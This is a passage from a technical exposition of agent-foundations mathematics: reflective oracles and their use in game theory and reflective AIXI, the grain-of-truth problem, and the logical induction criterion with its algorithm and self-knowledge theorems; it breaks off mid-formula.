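Another commenter had met similar problems and doubted that a stronger schema would help. If the distribution still had to satisfy reflection when the agent is supposed to take A, then A would not be the best action under that supposition, which contradicts the agent's taking it. The commenter suggested calculating the payoff of each action directly, without conditioning on the agent's choice. Several agents that do this in a game play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing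 strategy alone. The commenter also believed that every Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective distribution, but had not yet worked through the proof. Under this approach, both players defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma even though both would do better by cooperating, an outcome the commenter did not want to settle for.

When Yudkowsky announced the new logic in March 2013, there was still no worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. The paper on tiling agents that he and Herreshoff wrote that year did not supply one. Its main results are about agents that act on proofs, and it extends these results to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. It also extends them to probabilistic environments and expected utility, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this extension "very crude" and leave open what fundamental criterion a self-modifying probabilistic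 agent should use for its decisions.

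## Reflective oracles: randomness as a way to model oneself

The reflective distribution assigns a probability to every sentence of a rich mathematical language, and the button example showed that agents can go badly wrong when they act on it. To choose an action, an agent needs only the probability that a given program, perhaps its own, produces a given output. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an imaginary device that supplies these probabilities, even for programs that consult the device. The device answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction.

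### Questions a program can ask about itself

In the theory of computation, an oracle is a device that a program can query in a single step, and it may answer questions that no program could. The best-known example is the halting oracle, which reports whether a given ordinary program ever stops. It does not help agents that model each other, because an agent that calls the halting oracle is no longer an ordinary program, so another agent with the same oracle cannot in general predict it.

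A reflective oracle O answers questions about the machines that call it. These machines are programs that can also flip coins with any rational bias. A query (M, p) names a machine M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. The oracle returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its answers may be random, and separate calls are independent even when the query is the same. For machines that are certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if two conditions hold:

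- if M, running with O, outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty;
- if M, running with O, outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer, or choose between them with any odds.

Now take a machine M that asks the oracle about itself and does the opposite:

M = 1 − O(M, 0.5).

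A standard theorem of Stephen Kleene shows that a program can contain its own description. If M outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, the oracle returns 1, so M always outputs 0, which is a contradiction. If the probability is below 0.5, the oracle returns 0, so M always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5, which requires the oracle's answer to be a fair coin flip.

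The probabilistic liar G also has probability 0.5, but that result requires infinitesimals because the system must assign probabilities to statements about an exact value. The oracle doesn't need them, because it gives only yes-or-no answers and can choose between them with a coin flip.

M might try to detect the oracle's randomness by asking twice. Suppose it outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. If the oracle returns 1 with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q². The earlier argument still forces this to be 0.5, so q must be about 0.71. M can observe that the answers differ, but the oracle's probabilities already account for how M responds to that.

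A machine can nevertheless learn its own output probability to any precision. It queries the oracle on whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and continues, halving the interval each time. If the probability is exactly 1/2, the first answer is random, but all the later ones narrow the interval towards 1/2. After ten queries, the interval is less than a thousandth wide. No finite number of queries establishes an exact value, just as the reflection schema gives certainty only about open intervals.

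Machines that may run forever need a more general rule, which Fallenstein and her co-authors give in an appendix. The oracle must return 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and must return 0 if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Consider a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and never stops otherwise. The oracle returns 1 for p below 0.3 and 0 for p above 0.5. It switches from 1 to 0 at some cutoff between these values, and the choice of cutoff determines how the remaining 0.2 probability is divided between the two outputs.

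### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof uses the same fixed-point theorem as the proof for the reflective distribution. Two lists of numbers describe a candidate oracle. For each query, query(M, p) is the chance that the oracle returns 1. For each machine, eval(M) is the chance that the machine outputs 1. Any such pair of lists can be corrected as follows:

1. Set query(M, p) to 1 if eval(M) is above p, and to 0 if it is below p. If they are equal, any value from 0 to 1 will do.
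2. Recalculate eval(M) by following M for one step. If M halts, use its output. If it flips a coin, take the average of the eval values of the two resulting states, weighted by the coin's odds. If it calls the oracle, take the average weighted by query.

Each pair of lists has a non-empty convex set of possible corrections. The freedom at eval(M) = p removes the jump that would otherwise prevent a fixed point. By the theorem, some pair is therefore among its own corrections, and its query list is a reflective oracle. For the contrary machine M, correction changes eval(M) to 1 − query(M, 0.5), and a pair can be among its own corrections only if both numbers are 0.5.

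The general proof gives no method for finding the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof for finite sets of queries whose machines call the oracle only about each other, and only a bounded number of times. They construct a game in which each player has two choices and the Nash equilibria correspond to oracles that answer those queries correctly, so any algorithm for finding equilibria will find such an oracle.

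### Matching pennies

An agent in this framework lives inside a world program, which computes what happens. The agent can be one part of that program among others. It has two actions, 0 and 1, and a utility function with values between 0 and 1. It follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by the consequences the action would cause. Let W(a) be the world in which the agent's action is replaced by a, and let u be the utility of the outcome. Define a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

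(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

On average, this is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent queries the oracle once, with (E, 1/2), and takes the action it returns. Suppose action 0 pays $20, with utility 1, and action 1 pays $15, with utility 0.75. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20.

The agent never simulates the world itself, which matters when the world contains other agents. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both are ordinary programs and each tries to run the other's code, neither ever finishes. Even if they could finish, they couldn't both predict correctly, since each would use its prediction to win and only one can win.

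Suppose the players use a reflective oracle. Let 1 stand for heads, and let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. Winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. For the first player, heads has expected utility y and tails has 1 − y, so that player's machine E outputs 1 with probability y. For the second player, heads has expected utility 1 − x and tails has x, so the second player's machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

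If y were above 1/2, the first player would certainly choose heads. Then x would be 1, so the second player would certainly choose tails and y would be 0. If y were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make it 1. So y = 1/2, and a similar argument gives x = 1/2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. All the randomness comes from the oracle's answers to two questions about exact ties, since neither player randomises on its own.

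For any finite set of such agents, their choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries reflectively. Every Nash equilibrium also arises from some reflective oracle. The players here are ordinary parts of a computable world, whereas classical game theory starts with a list of players and treats them as special objects. The equilibrium follows from each player maximising expected utility.

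Suppose instead that two drivers each choose a side of the road and both want to match. Both machines then output 1 with the probability that the other driver chooses 1. Three equilibria satisfy the conditions: both choose 0, both choose 1, or both choose at random with even odds. Each corresponds to a different oracle. If the drivers coordinate, it is because they share an oracle whose answers already determine which equilibrium they play.

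Sharing an oracle does not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Let mutual cooperation be worth 2/3, mutual defection 1/3, defecting against a cooperator 1, and cooperating against a defector 0. Defecting then yields 1/3 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If action 1 is cooperation, E outputs 1 with probability 1/3, so the agent defects, even against an exact copy of itself.

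### The grain-of-truth problem

So far each agent has known which world it is in, or has had a fixed set of hypotheses about it. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the standard idealised model of an agent that learns about an unknown world. It gives some prior probability to every computable environment, favours simple ones, updates on what it observes and maximises expected reward. Its beliefs generalise Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by weighing all the programs that might be producing it. AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains another AIXI. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaces the Turing machines in AIXI's hypotheses with machines that can call a reflective oracle. The resulting agents can reason about environments that contain equally powerful reasoners.

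Game theorists had met this difficulty in another form. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, start with beliefs about each other's strategies, and always choose what looks best given those beliefs. If every player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who don't know which strategies in the class the others are using.

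Small classes are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed time, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. A Bayesian player who expects a strategy of this kind will cooperate until the other player seems about to defect, then defect for good, and this response is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

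Adding the missing best responses does not help either, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. If player 2 starts to consider player 1's actual strategy, player 2's beliefs change, and player 2's best response may change too. Player 1 may not have considered this new response, and adding it changes player 1's best response in turn. A solution has to be a fixed point of this process.

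Reflective oracles supply one. Leike and his co-authors take the class of all environments that a machine with access to a fixed reflective oracle can compute. A weighted mixture of all these environments is also in the class, since the oracle fills in the probabilities for machines that never halt. An optimal policy for any environment in the class is also computable with the oracle. This is less obvious, because estimates of two actions' values, however precise, cannot settle which action to take when the values are exactly equal. The agent instead makes a query like the one in matching pennies, and in a tie it follows the oracle's answer. A Bayesian agent can therefore give positive probability to worlds that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power.

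### Approximating the oracle

Reflective oracles are of practical interest only if a program can approximate one. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, which means that a program can print, for each query, an endless series of guesses that converges to the oracle's probability. Anyone who runs the program can stop at any time and take the latest guess, but cannot tell how close it is.

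The program lists all the queries and searches a tree of partial oracles. At level k, a partial oracle assigns an answer probability to each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. The program runs the machines in those queries for k steps and rejects any assignment that already violates the reflection conditions. It then extends a surviving assignment to the next level, or backtracks if no extension passes. Each assignment has finitely many extensions, and the tree has an infinite path because a reflective oracle is known to exist. The search therefore revises each level only finitely many times, and the resulting path converges to a reflective oracle.

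Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit computable, but that for any fixed margin, a version that comes within that margin of the best expected reward is limit computable. Optimal policies for computable multi-agent environments are limit computable if the agents use the oracle that the search finds.

The result also shows that reflective oracles are weaker than they look. No machine can decide, for every program and with every reflective oracle, whether the program halts. If one could, it would work with the limit-computable oracle. A second machine could then use the first to calculate the oracle's answer to a question about the second machine's behaviour, without asking the oracle that question, and do the opposite. The second machine's behaviour would be deterministic, so the oracle answering at random would not avoid the contradiction.

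### What the players converge to

A grain of truth ensures good predictions of what actually happens, but it does not ensure good play in an unknown game. Leike and his co-authors construct two Bayesian players of matching pennies who do not know what game they are in. The first repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time and the second one third. Both could do better, but each starts out nearly certain that deviating from its routine would mean zero reward forever. Neither ever tests this belief, so play never approaches an equilibrium.

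They propose Thompson sampling as the remedy. From time to time, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current credences, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. This provides enough exploration that, for any computable game and any margin ε, the probability that each agent is within ε of its best response tends to 1. The guarantee covers only situations that arise, because agents learning the game cannot learn what would have happened in other situations. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs of the multi-agent results.

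The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied directly to known repeated games. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), who include two of that paper's authors, concede in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that it did not fully formulate or prove this. They construct the required class of strategies explicitly, extend reflective oracles to more than two symbols, and prove the convergence. With probability 1, play eventually comes within any chosen margin of an approximate Nash equilibrium. The result does not require players to know that the others are Bayesian, although the 2016 paper had said this was necessary.

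John Nachbar's theorem, one of the earlier results that seemed to rule out such a class, does not apply here because one of its assumptions fails with a reflective oracle. The theorem assumes, roughly, that for every randomising strategy in the class there is also a deterministic one that always chooses an action the first might have taken. But with a reflective oracle, a strategy can ask at each time t what the t-th machine on a list would probably do, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore eventually takes an action that this strategy would never take.

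Dean Foster and Peyton Young prove their theorem for games in which a small random real number is added to each payoff. Exact ties then almost never occur, so rational players of matching pennies stop randomising, and they can't both predict each other and play well. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it cannot include arbitrary real perturbations. They also say that the oracle, through its treatment of machines that never halt, can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the objection, but the convergence then depends on an oracle that adjusts everyone's beliefs to produce ties.

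Meulemans and his co-authors change the agents' beliefs about themselves. Each agent holds a single set of beliefs about a universe that contains both itself and its environment, and predicts its own actions along with its observations. Its choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. An agent that acts on this evidence follows evidential decision theory, which favours the action it would be best to learn one had taken. In a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, such an agent cooperates, because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

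Meulemans and colleagues report a proof that these agents, given a grain of truth, converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria". In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. The beliefs about correlation may be wrong, and reaching an equilibrium based on the true correlations takes further conditions. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that there is a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

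### Predicting one's own later choices

The proof-based parent could not approve a successor because it could not prove that the successor's theorems would be true. A parent with a reflective oracle can instead ask which action has the higher expected utility, where action 1 is installing the successor and action 0 is the fallback, as long as the resulting world program is sure to halt. The successor may be an exact copy that consults the same oracle. The parent needs no soundness schema because it reasons about what the successor will do, without having to accept the successor's conclusions as true.

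Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and co-authors proposed in 2023, takes this further by predicting its future actions from a model of itself instead of planning them. It then chooses the next action that looks best given the prediction. Catt and co-authors assumed that the self-model's candidate policies included the agent's actual policy, but gave no class of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues show that policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class. Whether Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches that of an agent that plans fully is still unknown, because the convergence argument needs a technical condition that nobody has verified for any pair of policy and environment classes.

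Predicting a successor in this way is different from trusting it. An agent that foresees its later self wasting an opportunity will allow for that, as it would for a broken machine. It can approve a good successor and reject a bad one on their merits, which the Löbian obstacle prevented. But it does so by looking up the successor's behaviour, whereas the Vingean principle concerns a successor whose particular actions the parent cannot predict. Here parent and successor have the same oracle, so neither can be much better than the other at predicting what programs do.

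The parent's confidence also depends on the oracle being reflective. The theorem that the agent maximises expected utility assumes this, and the agent neither proves it nor learns it from experience. The soundness that a proof-based agent would have to prove is part of the oracle's definition. Logical inductors, by contrast, learn about their own beliefs by computation.

### Which oracle?

Many reflective oracles exist, and the definition does not select one. If one driver consults an oracle under which everyone chooses the left and the other consults an oracle under which everyone chooses the right, they collide, even though each oracle is reflective. Wyeth and his co-authors find it hard to justify assuming that all players share an oracle. They consider the assumption sensible for a single agent modelling itself and, more speculatively, for members of a common culture or parts of one mind.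 The first case includes an agent and its later self, so the assumption is least troublesome for self-trust, provided the agent keeps the same oracle when it rewrites itself.

The choice of oracle can also bring in arbitrary information. For a machine that never halts, the oracle may return any consistent answers. Wyeth et al. conclude that every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. One such distribution gives probability 1 to a list of which programs halt, so a suitable oracle could reveal that list, though no method of extracting it works with all oracles. The limit-computable oracle has less room for such information, but where consistency leaves an answer open, the answer still depends on arbitrary details, such as the order in which the search lists the queries.

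Even the limit-computable oracle leaves no logical uncertainty about computations that finish. Let M output 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7, and 0 otherwise. A single query (M, 1/2) reveals whether the digit is 7. The search for partial oracles can replace the oracle in practice, but it runs each machine for only a limited number of steps at each stage. Until it has run M to the end, the probability it assigns to the digit being 7 may depend only on which branch of the tree it tried first, and need not be close to the one tenth that a real reasoner would give.

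## Logical induction: beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

A reasoner that cannot yet compute a distant digit of π still needs sensible probabilities for its possible values. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor proposed a standard for such reasoners in *Logical Induction*. They treat probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise.

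The logical induction criterion is a weaker form of the bookmaker test for coherence, which only a logically omniscient agent can pass. An agent meets the criterion if no bookmaker who can compute bets efficiently can win unlimited amounts from it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve features that a good reasoner should have, including calibration, self-knowledge and self-trust. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the criterion to secure only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow from it.

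### Theorems, prices and traders

A deductive process D is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains the theorems available on day n. For Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, Dₙ could contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

On each day n, the reasoner sets a price ℙₙ(φ) for every sentence φ. Prices are rational numbers from 0 to 1, and they serve as the reasoner's probabilities. A market is a computable sequence of these daily price lists.

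A trader has a strategy for each day that determines how many shares of certain sentences to buy at that day's prices, with negative numbers meaning sales. The number of shares can depend on all the prices so far, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price cannot make the trade jump. A trader is efficiently computable if some program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

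The continuity requirement is needed because of sentences like the probabilistic liar, a sentence G equivalent to "the price of G today is below 0.5". A trader that bought G below 0.5 and sold it at 0.5 or above would profit at any price. But a continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, and the market can be set at that price.

The shares also need a value before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, following the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true, though it may assign "false" to theorems that D has not yet reached. In a given world, a trader's holdings are worth its cash balance, plus $1 for each share it has bought of a sentence true in that world, minus $1 for each such share it has sold.

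A trader can profit even from sentences that never get settled. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ on its own, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30, spending $5 in total. Once D contains "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

The two central definitions are now short:

- A trader *exploits* a market relative to D if the values of its holdings, taken over every day n and every world plausible on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound.
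- A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to D if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to D.

A market that satisfies the criterion is a logical inductor. It is a logical inductor over a theory T if D eventually rules out exactly the worlds inconsistent with T.

### Buying theorems at 60 cents

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but T cannot prove this in general. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is easy to write down, and T can prove it by tracing the program's run to the end, but this may take far more than n days. Now suppose the market prices φₙ at $0.60 on infinitely many days n.

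A trader buys one share at this price and waits until D proves the sentence. The share is then worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader has gained $0.40, and it buys the next φₙ on offer at $0.60. It never has more than $0.60 at risk, and after r completed rounds it has gained 0.40 × r dollars. The value of its holdings has a lower bound but no upper bound, so it exploits the market.

So in a logical inductor, φₙ can cost $0.60 or less on day n only finitely many times. The same argument works for any price below $1, so ℙₙ(φₙ) approaches 1. Eventually the market prices these theorems near $1 before D can prove them, however long the proofs are. The theorem's index need not match the day. Since φ₁, φ₄, φ₉ and so on also form an efficiently computable sequence, the price of the n²th theorem on day n approaches $1 too.

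The trader has to wait between purchases. Suppose it bought a share every day at $0.60, and D proved φₙ only on day 2ⁿ. On day 100 it would own 100 shares, only six of them in proved sentences. In a plausible world where the other 94 sentences are false, it would have lost $54. Its possible losses would keep growing, which the definition of exploitation excludes. The trader's purchases must also vary continuously with the price. For instance, it could buy a full share at $0.60 or less, nothing at $0.61 or more, and a fraction in between.

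### An algorithm that satisfies the criterion

*Logical Induction* proves that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor. The algorithm combines all efficient traders into one large trader, the trading firm, and sets prices at which the firm gains almost nothing.

1. **List the traders.** No program can tell in general which programs run in polynomial time. The algorithm therefore lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops the program when it exceeds the time the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.
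2. **Cap their losses.** For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm creates a version that can never lose more than b dollars in a plausible world. It scales down any trade that might exceed the limit. A trader that exploits the market has some finite limit on its losses, so for a large enough b the cap never affects it.
3. **Combine them.** The kth trader with budget b enters the firm with weight 2^(−k−b). These weights shrink fast enough that the firm as a whole can never lose more than $2. If any efficient trader exploits the market, one of its capped versions makes unlimited profits, and so does the firm.
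4. **Set the prices.** Each day, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm's trades that day gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

The last step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. We can adjust any list of prices for the finitely many sentences the firm might trade that day by adding to each price the number of shares the firm would buy, then replacing any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. This adjustment is continuous because the firm's strategy is, so by the theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either leaves a sentence alone, buys it for $1 or sells it for $0, so it can't make a profit. For example, if the firm would buy 0.5 − p shares of φ at price p, the adjustment always gives 0.5, and the firm doesn't trade at that price.

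The exact fixed point may involve irrational prices, so the algorithm searches for rational prices close enough to it. The permitted gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to at most $1, so the firm's profits are limited and no efficient trader exploits the market.

### Beliefs in the limit and along the way

Many properties of logical inductors have the same kind of proof, which shows that a trader could profit if the property failed. For example, the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.50, a trader could buy one share below $0.40, sell it above $0.50 before buying another, and gain at least $0.10 in each cycle.

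The limiting prices, written ℙ∞, form a coherent distribution. If a theorem had a limiting price of $0.90, a trader could wait until D proved it and then gain about $0.10 a day by buying a share every day. A similar but weaker result holds at finite times for sentences that T relates to each other. In the example of the slow program, the prices of "the output on input n is 0", "is 1" and "is 2" must add up to nearly 1 on day n once n is large. This holds even if the prices don't indicate which output is correct.

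Suppose that no efficient trader, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out digits of π that are 7 more or less often than one time in ten. The price of "this digit is 7" then approaches 0.1 for digits far enough along that the market cannot compute them in time. If efficient traders can exploit a pattern in the digits, the prices must come to reflect it.

Logical inductors are also non-dogmatic in the limit. If T does not refute φ, then ℙ∞(φ) is above 0, and if T does not prove φ, then ℙ∞(φ) is below 1. The first claim holds because a trader could otherwise exploit the market. A trader with one dollar could buy one share of φ when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on, spending less than $1 in total. If the price tended to 0, the trader would collect infinitely many shares, and their plausible value would grow without bound because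 a world in which φ is true would always remain plausible.

If T is consistent, a logical inductor over T learns to expect that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than f(n) symbols, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. But T cannot prove the general statement "T is consistent", so the probability the inductor assigns to that statement converges to a limit below 1. No computable method that is coherent in the limit can always approach certainty about a true general claim as it checks more and more cases.

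Non-dogmatism also lets us add new assumptions to the market. If ψ is consistent with T, conditioning every day's prices on ψ produces a logical inductor over T together with ψ. So one can start with no axioms beyond logic and add those of arithmetic later by conditioning.

An agent that maximises expected utility needs expectations of quantities as well as probabilities of sentences. For a quantity X that T proves to lie between 0 and 1, the expectation on day n is

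𝔼ₙ(X) = (1/n) × [ℙₙ("X > 0") + ℙₙ("X > 1/n") + … + ℙₙ("X > (n−1)/n")].

If the prices on day 4 for X being above 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the expectation of X is the average of these prices, 0.6. Expectations defined this way always stay between 0 and 1, and they converge. Multiplying the value of each interval by the probability that X lies in it, then adding the results, could give a total above 1, because an early market may give several intervals high prices at once. Expectations also add up correctly in the long run. If T proves that Zₙ = Xₙ + Yₙ for every n, and a program can write the three sequences down efficiently, the difference between 𝔼ₙ(Zₙ) and 𝔼ₙ(Xₙ) + 𝔼ₙ(Yₙ) tends to 0.

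### Convergence without a timetable

These guarantees all concern the long run, and no general method can calculate when the long run begins. If a program could calculate, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε, we could decide whether any sentence has a proof. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, look for a margin ε and a day, later than the one the program gives for that margin, on which the price was at or below 1 − ε. If the sentence has no proof, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability for a theory that can describe computations, so no such program can exist for any logical inductor.

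The trading firm's weights show roughly how weak the protection against any particular trader is. The firm can lose at most $2 and gain at most $1. The third trader on the list, with a budget of $2, has a weight of 1/32, so its profits can never exceed $96. For the hundredth trader, with a budget of $1, the limit is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. These are only upper bounds, but the proof provides nothing tighter. If the trader that buys theorems at $0.60 were that far down the list, it could have more than 10³¹ profitable rounds before the proof guaranteed that prices would rise.

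The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds each day's prices by trying one list of rational numbers after another and checking each against every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. *Logical Induction* describes it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also has no method for allocating computing time among questions. Because the prices result from competition among all the traders, it is hard to see why any particular belief changed. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism is "not very transparent".

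The most serious weakness for an agent that must act may be that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. If we change its prices on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor. We could, for example, set every price to 0 for the first billion days. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any given day, including the day an agent decides whether to build a successor.

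### Starting from the limiting prices

Although the prices improve toward their limit ℙ∞, there are two problems with using ℙ∞ from the first day. No program can compute ℙ∞, so it isn't a market in the sense defined above. The definition of exploitation still makes sense for uncomputable prices, and an efficient trader can exploit ℙ∞ if T is consistent and can describe computations.

The trader relies on ℙ∞ pricing every refutable sentence at exactly 0, even before D has refuted it. Let h be a program that, on input k, runs the deductive process up to day 2k and checks whether D₂ₖ rules out the sentence "h(k) = 1". If so, h outputs 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. If D₂ₖ did rule the sentence out, h(k) would be 1 and T could prove it, so T would be inconsistent. Hence h(k) is 0, and D refutes "h(k) = 1" only after day 2k.

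For every k, the trader buys one share of "h(k) = 1" on each of the k days from day k + 1 to day 2k. The shares are free, so it can never lose money. On day 2k it owns k shares of a sentence that is still true in some plausible world, where its holdings are worth at least k dollars. These values have no upper bound, so the trader exploits ℙ∞. A logical inductor must charge for such shares. Their prices may tend to 0, but the trader's total spending must grow without limit, or the same strategy would succeed.

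How much this matters is debatable. The trader never collects its winnings, since D eventually refutes every sentence it holds, and ℙ∞ is always right on sentences that T settles. In an online discussion of the criterion, one participant noted that a weaker version would allow constant prices. The participant recalled, though unsure of the technical conditions, that the two versions agree for algorithms that must work with every deductive process. On this view, the weaker version would only add prices tailored to one particular deductive process, which would rely on foreknowledge instead of induction. The example does show that the criterion rules out prices that are too confident for what D has proved so far, even when that confidence is correct, so it does not measure accuracy.

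## What a logical inductor believes about itself and its later beliefs

A logical inductor is a program, so any theory T that can describe computations can describe the inductor's prices. T can also describe its own proofs. The inductor must therefore price sentences about T's consistency, its own prices that day, and the prices it will set later. *Logical Induction* proves theorems for all three cases, assuming that T is consistent and can describe every computable function.

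### Confidence in the axioms

Let g be a computable function, and let Cₙ be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction in T has g(n) or fewer symbols". Then

ℙₙ(Cₙ) → 1 as n grows.

Each Cₙ is a theorem of T, since only finitely many proofs are that short and a proof in T can check them one by one. The check may take far longer than n days, but Cₙ itself is short because it contains the program for g instead of the number g(n). The result therefore follows from the argument about the trader that buys theorems at $0.60 and waits for their proofs. The same argument works for any other consistent theory. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to expect no contradiction in ZFC within any such bound, even though Peano arithmetic cannot prove that ZFC is consistent.

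*Logical Induction* acknowledges that these results are unimpressive alone, because a program that assumes consistency until it finds a contradiction would match them. Such a program does badly on inconsistent theories whose contradictions are hard to find. Take a slow program that only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, and let Tₙ be T plus the false axiom "on input n, the program outputs 3". Each Tₙ is inconsistent, but showing this may require running the slow program to the end. Until then, the first program assumes that Tₙ is consistent. A logical inductor's price for "Tₙ is inconsistent" on day n tends to 1, because this sentence is also a theorem that a trader can buy.

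By contrast, the inductor's probability for "T is consistent" has a limit below 1, but for each fixed number N, its probability for "no contradiction has a proof of N or fewer symbols" converges to 1. The remaining doubt therefore concerns a proof of non-standard length, and the deductive process never produces evidence against one. The reflective distribution's failure of omega-consistency had the same source. Similarly, if a program never stops but T cannot prove this, the inductor never becomes certain of it, but it learns not to expect the program to stop within g(n) steps.

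These results are about trust in T. Trust in the inductor's own prices raises a further problem, because sentences about those prices can be versions of the liar paradox.

### Knowing today's prices

Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … and an interval from a to b. Choose margins δₙ that shrink to 0 and are easy to compute. By the introspection theorem, there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

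- if ℙₙ(φₙ) lies between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, then ℙₙ("a < ℙₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ;
- if ℙₙ(φₙ) lies below a − δₙ or above b + δₙ, then ℙₙ("a < ℙₙ(φₙ) < b") < εₙ.

Suppose φₙ costs $0.75 on day n. T then proves the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is between 0.7 and 0.8", because T can prove what the inductor's program outputs through day n. A trader can see the price of φₙ, so it buys the sentence about that price whenever that sentence is cheap, and collects $1 when D proves it. If φₙ costs $0.90, the sentence about its price is false and the trader sells that sentence. The trader's purchases must vary continuously with the price of φₙ, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.7 or 0.8, and the theorem therefore guarantees nothing within δₙ of an endpoint.

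When the reflective distribution's probability for a sentence lies in an open interval, the distribution is certain that it does. A logical inductor is only nearly certain, and its early prices can be completely wrong, but a program can compute it. Its guarantee also covers only sequences of sentences, so on a given day it may not yet have learned how its price for a particular sentence φ relates to its price for a statement about that price.

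It isn't obvious that a good reasoner should have this kind of self-knowledge. *Logical Induction* raises the possibility of knowing something without knowing that one knows it, and the question of where the regress of knowing that one knows should stop. Applying the theorem to its own conclusions extends the inductor's self-knowledge to any fixed number of levels, with an error at each level that tends to zero.

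There is a version for expectations too:

ℙₙ(φₙ) − 𝔼ₙ("ℙₙ(φₙ)") → 0.

The quotation marks show that the inductor is estimating the result of a computation that T describes. Here that computation is the inductor's own, and the estimate is close to the price it actually assigns. The same holds with an expectation 𝔼ₙ(Xₙ) in place of the price.

### Liar sentences with a date

For each n, let Gₙ be a sentence equivalent to "ℙₙ(Gₙ) < 0.8". Then

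ℙₙ(Gₙ) → 0.8,

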